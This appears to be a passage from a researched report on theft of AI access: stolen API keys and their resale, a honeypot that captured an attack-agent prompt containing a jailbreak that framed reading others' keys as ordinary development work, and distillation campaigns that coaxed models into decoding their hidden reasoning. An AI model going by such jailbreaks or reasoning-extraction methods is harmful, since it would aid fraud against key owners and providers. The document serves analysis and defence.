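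Sometimes the owner has done nothing careless. For years, Google told developers that certain keys, such as those that put a map on a web page, weren't secret. Truffle Security, another company that searches for leaked secrets, reported in February 2026 that these old keys could also call Gemini once somebody enabled it in the same project. It found 2,863 such live keys on public web pages.

Security researchers found all of these exposed keys, but criminals may not have stolen them. A key in a deleted copy of somebody's project may sit there for years without a criminal ever seeing it. Criminals can find a key in plain view on GitHub much sooner. In 2025 the security company Entro deliberately leaked Amazon keys in public places and recorded the first attempt to use them after 17 minutes on average. The scans also don't show the maximum amount of theft, because they miss keys that thieves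 take from private computers.

### Stealing keys that were never public

Infostealers used to mainly target data saved in web browsers. Two of them, LUMMAC.V2 and ACRSTEALER, now also look for the settings files that AI coding tools keep on a developer's computer, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, which summarises GTIG's September findings. These files often hold paid API keys in plain text and details of where the company sends its model requests. UNC6780 collects the same kinds of keys through poisoned packages.

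Other thieves get the user to hand over access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a fake portal for joining a community of LLM users, run by a group that Google tracks as UNC6993. Visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token. Services issue these tokens after login, so whoever holds one can skip the password and the code sent to the owner's phone. People who share access among themselves are also targets. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that criminals were taking keys from users of One API and New API, who often live in countries that censor AI. Both programs manage access to several models.

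AI has made collecting credentials faster. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an intruder who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems and given an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. The resulting group of AI agents planned, built and ran a mass search for credentials in less than six hours. They scanned for vulnerable servers, dealt with errors and changed network addresses without a person stepping in, and they compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other parties. Help Net Security points out that the traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business because it came from the first victim's cloud.

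GTIG also found a server running a system called "Recon". The server at first exposed a directory of instruction and memory files for AI agents, which soon became a working dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. This is much better evidence of theft than a scan of GitHub, because an attacker already had the secrets. But the total doesn't separate AI keys from other secrets, and the dashboard's checking function suggests that some no longer worked.

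Thieves have to check a stolen key discreetly, or the owner will revoke it before anyone buys it. One group that gathers keys from GitHub sends each model a request too small to set off the victim's alerts, which serves the same purpose as the minus-one trick of 2024.

### What access sells for

The underground forums GTIG watches had far more buyers and sellers of AI accounts in 2026, and the average price more than doubled. Demand centred on Claude, Gemini and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Jamie Collier, an adviser at GTIG, told journalists in Warsaw that a private person's AI account fetches little but a company's sells well, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. This is probably because companies have higher usage limits and take longer to notice extra charges.

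Buyers still pay far less than the legitimate price. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%* reports that GTIG told the *Financial Times* it had seen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so the largest discount would bring one down to $6. This is consistent with the rise in prices, because access that doubled from 3% to 6% of the list price would still be very cheap, and 97% is the maximum discount, not the average.

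The doubling is hard to interpret without the starting price or the number of sales. If prices rose even as the number of sellers grew, demand probably grew faster than supply. But the mix may also have shifted towards company accounts, which would raise the average price even if no type of account became more expensive. Providers' bans may have contributed too. Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", a promise to replace a login for free if the provider blocks it, and buyers would hardly care about this if blocks were rare.

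The trade has also split into specialised jobs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant and published on 2 November, distinguishes the people who break into companies from those who run "LLM Mixers". A mixer pools stolen keys, meters each customer's use and sells access by subscription. Technically it is much the same as the reverse proxy Sysdig saw in 2024, but it adds a sales operation.

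One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concluded that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. The service has announced several outages on Telegram, which probably happened because victims found the intrusions and revoked their keys. Another operation, newapi.pro, got part of its supply from an attacker who registered a web address resembling one of a victim company's internal machines and sent the company's AI access through it.

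A low price does not prove theft, though. Poison Claude, a service that researchers at the identity company Okta examined, sells access to Claude at 5–15% of the official price. According to its website, it opens accounts that come with free introductory credit, such as $100 from Amazon, and spends the credit on its customers' requests. Amazon may well object, but this method involves no stolen keys. A configuration error let the researchers see that the service had 881 users, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). The case against Jet Night is stronger because Google has evidence beyond the low price. Investigators traced stolen keys used by the service back to a victim that had incurred the charges.

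Customers of these services also take a risk, because the operator can read every prompt and may pass off a cheaper model as the one advertised. Many customers are probably not criminals in the ordinary sense, since a large part of the market serves developers in China who can't get American models directly. Similar proxy networks also appear in distillation campaigns.

### Storm-2139, seen by the provider

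A provider can see what the same people are doing with keys stolen from many customers, while each customer sees only its own bill. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' keys to make images that its rules forbid. That December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four members of the network, which it called Storm-2139. They lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said that "creators" had written the tools, "providers" had adapted them and sold them at different levels of service, and "users" had made the images, which included sexual pictures of celebrities. The tools included software to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft hosts. The group was therefore selling stolen access with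 the restrictions removed, and its customers may have valued the lack of restrictions more than the discount.

Microsoft said that the group had collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources. In its original complaint, Microsoft was more cautious, alleging systematic key theft but admitting that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys. Even a provider with complete records of how a key was used may not know how it leaked, because the leak happens on the customer's side.

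The lawsuit produced some evidence that a technical investigation could not have. After the seizure, members speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft to blame one another, which at least confirmed that the operation existed.

### What a victim pays

Brucato's 2024 report contains a worked example of a bill. Amazon then let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2 in each region where it offered the model. A thousand tokens of input cost $0.008 and a thousand tokens of output cost $0.024. With equal amounts of each, the average is $0.016. A thief who used the full allowance in four regions all day would therefore cost the owner:

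- 500 × $0.016 = $8 a minute in one region
- $8 × 60 × 24 = $11,520 a day in one region
- $11,520 × 4 = $46,080 a day in total

The bill would range from about $23,000 if nearly all the tokens were input to about $69,000 if nearly all were output. Sysdig's estimate is a calculated worst case, not an actual bill. Sysdig later raised it to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

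By 2026, organisations were receiving actual bills of that size. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", with totals reaching $1 million at some organisations before they cut the thieves off. None of the Google passages quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* supports its claim that charges can reach six figures in six minutes, which is ten times faster than even $1 million in ten hours.

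In the biggest case, a thief supplying the service Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, and the victim faced nearly $1 million in charges. If those calls account for the whole sum, each cost about $2, which would buy 400,000 input tokens, or roughly three novels, at an illustrative price of $5 per million. That is far more than a person would normally type into a chatbot, though a coding agent that resends a large body of code at every step might use that much. Infor.pl's wording also allows for the charges having built up over more than the eight hours. This would fit better with Mandiant's general figure of "$100,000 in a single day", which is only about a tenth of the victim's charges.

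The thief made much less than the victim lost, whatever the period. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in $1 million a month. A bill measures the owner's loss, though the provider may later waive part of the charge.

Companies that don't use AI can also be victims. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company had its cloud provider's AI services switched off, and the intruders turned them on. Such a company is unlikely to be watching for model charges. UNC6993 tried to create more keys and enable more services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another thief signed victims up to pay-as-you-go contracts and chose the most expensive models. The thief kept creating and deleting accounts to get round the limits on each one, and checked the victim's billing page to see how the charges were mounting. One intruder disguised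 a backdoor account as a tool for reducing bills.

The cases Mandiant handled in 2026 were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. AI developers don't stand out on that list, which makes sense because any company with a cloud account is a potential target. The absence of Europe may reflect who hired Mandiant more than where thieves operate. Small firms are victims too, but are less likely to hire expensive investigators. In February 2026 a developer at a three-person company in Mexico wrote on Reddit that a stolen Gemini key had cost the company $82,000 in two days, compared with its normal spending of $180 a month.

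Google has not said how many cases there were. Collier said his team had seen only a few at the start of the year and now saw "a real ecosystem". He is in a good position to know, but responders also find more cases once they have named a problem and told their clients to look for it.

### Running models on someone else's machines

Some intruders want the victim's computers as well as its account with a model provider. ITmedia describes a case that Mandiant investigated, in which an attacker found a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed and used it to get into the company's Google Cloud systems. There the attacker turned on Google's Gemini Enterprise service, started powerful machines and installed LiteLLM and Manus, an AI agent. The attacker then changed the firewall so that outsiders could reach these over the internet.

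The attacker created a new account with editing rights and took its key to get back in later. They searched the company's data warehouse and found more passwords and keys. They also asked the cloud provider to raise the company's limit on Nvidia graphics chips and kept several large machines running at the company's expense.

The attacker also set up a system there that retrieved material from the victim's own data to answer questions, which makes this more than freeloading. A company that discovers such an intrusion through its bill may think it has lost only money, when the intruder has also been using an AI model to read its files.

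Spies do this too, as the UNC6508 case showed. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and the aim was to get around commercial providers' blocks.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, thinks the timing favours intruders because companies are still working out how much AI they need, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). A sudden jump in computing use may therefore look like a new project.

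### What decoys record

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of network addresses. According to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, most were routine probing. Visitors checked which models were available, tried stolen API keys or looked for exposed settings files.

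The operators of one visitor believed they had reached a working model and sent it the full instructions for an attack agent. The agent was meant to use the stolen model as its planner. It would look for new targets, break into common types of web software, take databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The request defined about 74 tools and included a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its safeguards) that described reading other people's keys and databases as ordinary development work.

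A day later, Symantec's decoy received a second request, from a different address, to have the model decode a string of text. The string was a script for installing a miner, apparently written for camera servers. The decoy ran neither the agent nor the script, so it shows what the operators wanted to do but not whether they have done it to anyone.

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran decoys between December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions. It named the main activity Operation Bizarre Bazaar and described a chain in which one party scanned the internet for open AI servers, a second tested what they could do, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold the access. Morin's later article for Sysdig, *LLMjacking*, treats the operation as the point where the crime became an organised business, with sales through Telegram and the chat service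 Discord. The 35,000 sessions also include probing of MCP servers, which made up about 60% of the traffic by late January and which Pillar thought might be a separate campaign.

Decoys count requests, which are single messages, and sessions, which are series of requests from one visitor. These counts don't measure the number of victims, because a decoy records only the traffic it receives and has no customer to bill. One busy scanner can also produce most of the total. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its own AI decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, and two network addresses accounted for 80,469 of them in eleven days. An attacker who keeps changing addresses, on the other hand, can look like many attackers. Some of the visitors to any decoy are also researchers counting exposed servers.

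To estimate the number of victims from such figures, we would need to know how many real servers are open, how many of these the same visitors reach, and how many hold a model worth using. Decoys are much better at showing how attackers behave. In 2024 the security company Permiso left a working Amazon key where thieves would find it, with full logging turned on. Whoever took it sent more than 75,000 requests in two days, almost all of them for sexual role-play, and Permiso had to pay about $3,500. This is one of the few cases in which anyone outside the criminal trade has observed the whole sequence, from the leaked key to the resulting charges.

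| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian: 1.28 million | AI-service secrets published on GitHub in 2025 | How many worked, and how many a thief found |
| "Recon" server: over 23,800 | Secrets of all kinds in an attacker's hands | How many were AI keys |
| Poison Claude: 881 | Customers of one cheap reseller | Whether any access came from a stolen key |
| Symantec: over 127,000 | Requests to a decoy | How many attackers there were, and whom else they reached |
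| Pillar Security: about 35,000 | Sessions on decoys | The same, and how many belonged to one operation |
| Mandiant: up to $1 million | Charges to a single victim | How many victims there were, and what they typically lost |

### From a stolen key to stolen weights

An API key lets its holder use a hosted model but doesn't provide a copy of it, so stealing more OpenAI keys, even thousands, doesn't bring a thief any closer to having OpenAI's weights.

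Keys to the services where companies store their own models are far more dangerous. In its 2025 study, Wiz found that an unnamed AI company had leaked a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a project. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Two years earlier, Lasso Security had found more than 1,600 working Hugging Face tokens in public code, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Both firms reported the tokens they found, and neither study showed that a criminal had used one to copy a model.

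LLMjackers often hold credentials for a company's whole cloud account, which may also give them access to its storage. Help Net Security reports that in one intrusion Mandiant investigated, the attacker searched a data warehouse for passwords and sensitive information and performed storage operations associated with data theft. If the company had kept a model there, the attacker could probably have taken it.

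No public case documents that last step. One reason may be that the resellers' customers want the newest Claude or GPT, and few would pay for a retailer's in-house model. An extortionist would see the value of such a model, though, and could buy the credentials from a group such as UNC6780. The breach at Mercor is the nearest public example, but nobody has claimed to have weights from it. The thieves who took the healthcare company's model in 2026 may also have used a stolen key, but how they got in is not public.

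## Copying a model through its outputs: what providers' logs show

Some of the proxy services that sell cheap access to Claude and ChatGPT also supply AI developers who want to train their own models on the answers. Providers' usage records show that someone collected answers on a very large scale, and sometimes contain good evidence of who it was.

### How answers become training data

The collector picks a skill, such as fixing faulty code, and writes thousands of tasks that require it. A program sends the tasks to the teacher model and saves the replies. The collector then runs the code, checks the sums or has a model grade the prose, and discards the bad replies. This leaves a set of tasks paired with good answers.

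Training on these pairs, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. For a task x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token adds 0.69 to this sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

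A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The teacher writes the tasks or grades the attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so in that part of the campaign DeepSeek was collecting scores rather than text to imitate.

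The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one small case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

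Models like o1 reason through a problem at length before they answer. Providers usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary. It is valuable to someone copying the model because a new model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer. Several of the campaigns described below tried to recover it.

Unlike someone who steals weights, someone who copies a model through its outputs must already have a competent model, must pay to train it, and improves it only in the skills they sample. Anthropic warns that the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, but someone with stolen weights can also train safeguards away. One advantage over theft is that the copy can be smaller and cheaper to run than the original. Another is that the copier can start again whenever the provider releases a better model. During a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, Anthropic released a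 new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### The accusations of February 2026

Within two weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused others of trying to copy their models through their outputs. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

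MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic identified MiniMax from its infrastructure and metadata (the technical details that accompany each request), then found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It used hundreds of accounts and several ways of accessing Claude, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers.

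The matches with named staff are the strongest part of this evidence, because a stranger's requests would be unlikely to include a Moonshot manager's details. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker, because AI developers are nearly always preparing a release.

Anthropic's argument that this was distillation depends on the content of the prompts, because knowing who sent them does not establish why. Fifty engineers who each asked Claude 30 questions a day would reach 150,000 in 100 days without collecting any training data. But DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, and to produce versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under censorship. These are strange requests for ordinary office work, but only Anthropic can check how common they were.

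OpenAI made its accusations in a memo sent to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February. Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, gives the memo's title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees disguising where their requests came from, and said employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. A provider's logs wouldn't normally contain a rival's code unless the rival's staff had asked the model to help write it, so OpenAI may have had another source for its claim about the code.

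On the same day as OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a description of a campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts. The prompts told Gemini to think in the user's language, and Google inferred that the collector wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning, so the campaign counts as an attempt under the grades used earlier. Google did not name the collector.

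By September, Google was regularly seeing such campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts across text, images, audio and video, according to SecurityBrief US. The thousandfold difference in prompts from the February campaign isn't evidence that copying grew by that much in seven months, because the February campaign was a case study, not necessarily the largest that Google had seen, and a count of prompts in one campaign doesn't measure how many campaigns there were.

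### Proxy networks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Customers it excludes go through proxy services, also known as "transfer stations". The operators open accounts in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and add stolen API keys. They then spread their customers' requests across these accounts and keys, and across the cloud companies that also offer Claude. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

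Proxy networks make attribution harder because the provider sees the proxy's network address instead of the customer's. One such network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so a programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with some code could share an account with a developer collecting training data. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another pool, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Any figure for one company's traffic therefore depends on how well Anthropic can separate the customers within a pool.

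Proxy operators can also save the conversations they relay and sell the transcripts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from such sellers. It also says that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offered Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to harvest conversations. That is plausible, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere.

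A provider would find it very hard to detect the sale of transcripts, because its log shows a real person asking a real question and the sale happens later. Counts of suspicious traffic therefore miss this kind of collection entirely. Lawfare expects the grey market to survive government efforts to disrupt it because selling access is so lucrative, and treats the transcripts as a by-product of that trade.

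### The campaigns Anthropic reported in September

The September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The averages in this table are calculated as if the traffic was spread over the whole of each period.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
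| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | | |

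The totals cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them directly is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. According to Jayaprakash's Reuters article on the report, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 860 exchanges per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which no person could keep up.

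Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It then extracted reasoning from at least some of the saved exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding tools made by other companies, such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and later replayed the conversations through Claude.

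The customers probably didn't know that their material was going to an American company. One, whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing his surveillance footage. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded contained working passwords for a Russian government database. This material also helps show where the traffic came from. If requests meant for Kimi reach Anthropic, Moonshot, or possibly someone reselling Kimi, must have forwarded them.

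These counts measure exchanges, not training examples. Some of the exchanges served customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. Anthropic did not say how many of the 151 million exchanges ended up in a training set.

### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Providers give the customer's software a coded stand-in for the model's hidden reasoning. The software can't read it, but sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from the same point. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these stand-ins, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used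 the successful ones in a larger campaign.

On 30 September OpenAI reported a similar attack on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and did not say how many had worked.

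Independent researchers had found the same kind of weakness. They gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, but stopped working after the researchers reported it to the companies. Their paper, dated 10 August, confirms that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show who else was doing it.

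OpenAI believed that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

The dates also limit how much this campaign could have contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models helped to train K3, but Moonshot released it on 16 July, eight days before the traffic peaked, and the earlier activity was light at first. Any reasoning that Moonshot collected at the peak could only have helped a later model.

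### What the US government alleges

The White House took up the companies' complaint in a memo published on 23 April. Its author, science adviser Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. PC Gamer reports that China's embassy called the claims "pure slander". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the memo came out a month before President Trump was due in Beijing for economic talks. The government may have relied on what the companies told it, so the memo isn't necessarily independent confirmation of their claims.

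On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), and says they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them.

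Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Although scale indicates how much the companies wanted the answers, it doesn't measure how much those answers contributed to their models' ability.

Some details in the advisory seem inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied from twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Another, Claude 3.7, came out after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it doesn't require a fraudulent account.

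The advisory also says Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published two days later, doesn't mention this. It says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up. The agencies may have information that Anthropic didn't publish. Even so, relying on any single entry in these lists without other evidence would be unwise.

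The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of collecting data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training of V3, not the research before it, but many people took it as the full cost of the model.

### Is it theft?

Distillation isn't illegal, according to the Reuters review. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that it was a standard technique. According to a US official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but doesn't tell companies to copy American models.

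OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which is not the same as theft. It is hard to argue that the answers themselves are stolen property. They are hardly trade secrets, because a provider sells them to anyone who pays. Copyright offers little help either, because American law doesn't protect text without a human author, and both companies' terms give customers whatever rights exist in the output. A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret, because providers try to conceal it.

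The way a developer gets access to a model can be criminal, whatever the legal status of the model's answers. A developer that buys an ordinary subscription and trains on the answers has broken a contract, but one that knowingly pays with stolen cards, or uses another company's API key, is taking part in fraud regardless of what it asks the model.

Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, an American company, had also trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. The American companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. That doesn't excuse the use of stolen cards, but it makes it harder for these companies to argue that training on somebody else's text is theft in itself.

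American officials have mostly reserved the word "theft" for the worst cases. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over covert, large-scale campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". He also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. Just Security argues for using both measures in stages because, it says, the companies' technical defences haven't been enough. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had put no Chinese developer on the list over distillation. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs.

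### How much did the copied answers contribute?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, including better engineering and data. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

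A provider's logs normally end when it delivers the answers, so they can't show whether a collector trained on them, used them only to test its own model, or threw them away. SenseTime is an exception because it used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's own records cover part of how it used the answers. Anthropic also says that Alibaba trained three versions of Qwen on Claude's reasoning, but doesn't explain how it knows.

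Some Chinese researchers have confirmed using other companies' models to produce training data. Besides the work in Shanghai, the Reuters review cites an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These disclosures are better evidence than any log that outputs were used for training, but they concern published research projects, not the companies' flagship models.

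Judging roughly by volume, the campaigns were far too small to replace pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, but easily large enough to affect how a model reasons, writes code and uses tools. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Post-training, the later stage, needs far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, which it said came largely from its own models. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is nearly 190 times that number, and even its count for Zhipu is four times as large.

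Outside tests of the accused models provide suggestive evidence of copying at best. In 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, used a classifier that matched about 74% of DeepSeek-R1's writing to OpenAI's style. But the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model could pick up that style without anyone collecting answers from OpenAI. When the journal *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek said that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning, but that the web pages it trained on might have contained AI-written text. Other groups have since reproduced the basic effect of R1's reinforcement learning on small models, so the method works without another model's answers.

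The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because providers' safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If so, Zhipu had been relying on American models' answers. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and in the same week Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times its size. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, so it will be harder to attribute any further delay to the safeguards.

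Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power, because they disrupt the post-training of models released between flagships. He thought the computing limits would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs that flagships need. The volume of queries in providers' logs is consistent with his view.

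The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures. Moonshot's forwarding of customers' requests to Claude also suggests that Kimi was not yet as good as Claude, because Moonshot would otherwise have had little reason to forward them except to collect more answers.

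## How theft of weights, keys and model behaviour is detected

Thefts of weights, keys and model behaviour leave traces in different places, so each needs its own detection methods. Companies describe their defences far more often than they publish test results, so it is hard to tell how well these methods work. Most measurements come from researchers working with small models and public chat logs.

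### Who opened the weights, and how much data left

A developer can watch for theft of weights by monitoring requests for access to them and data leaving the network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published at the launch of Claude Opus 4, describes controls on both. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

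Requiring two people to approve access is mainly meant to prevent theft, since an intruder who has taken over one employee's account can't get the weights with that account alone. It also makes the access log more useful. If every legitimate access has a recorded reason and an approver, any access without them is suspicious, and analysts don't have to guess whether a download at two in the morning was normal. But the log records only that an approved person opened the files, not what that person did with them afterwards, so it may not reveal theft by someone like Linwei Ding, who was authorised to open the Google documents he copied.

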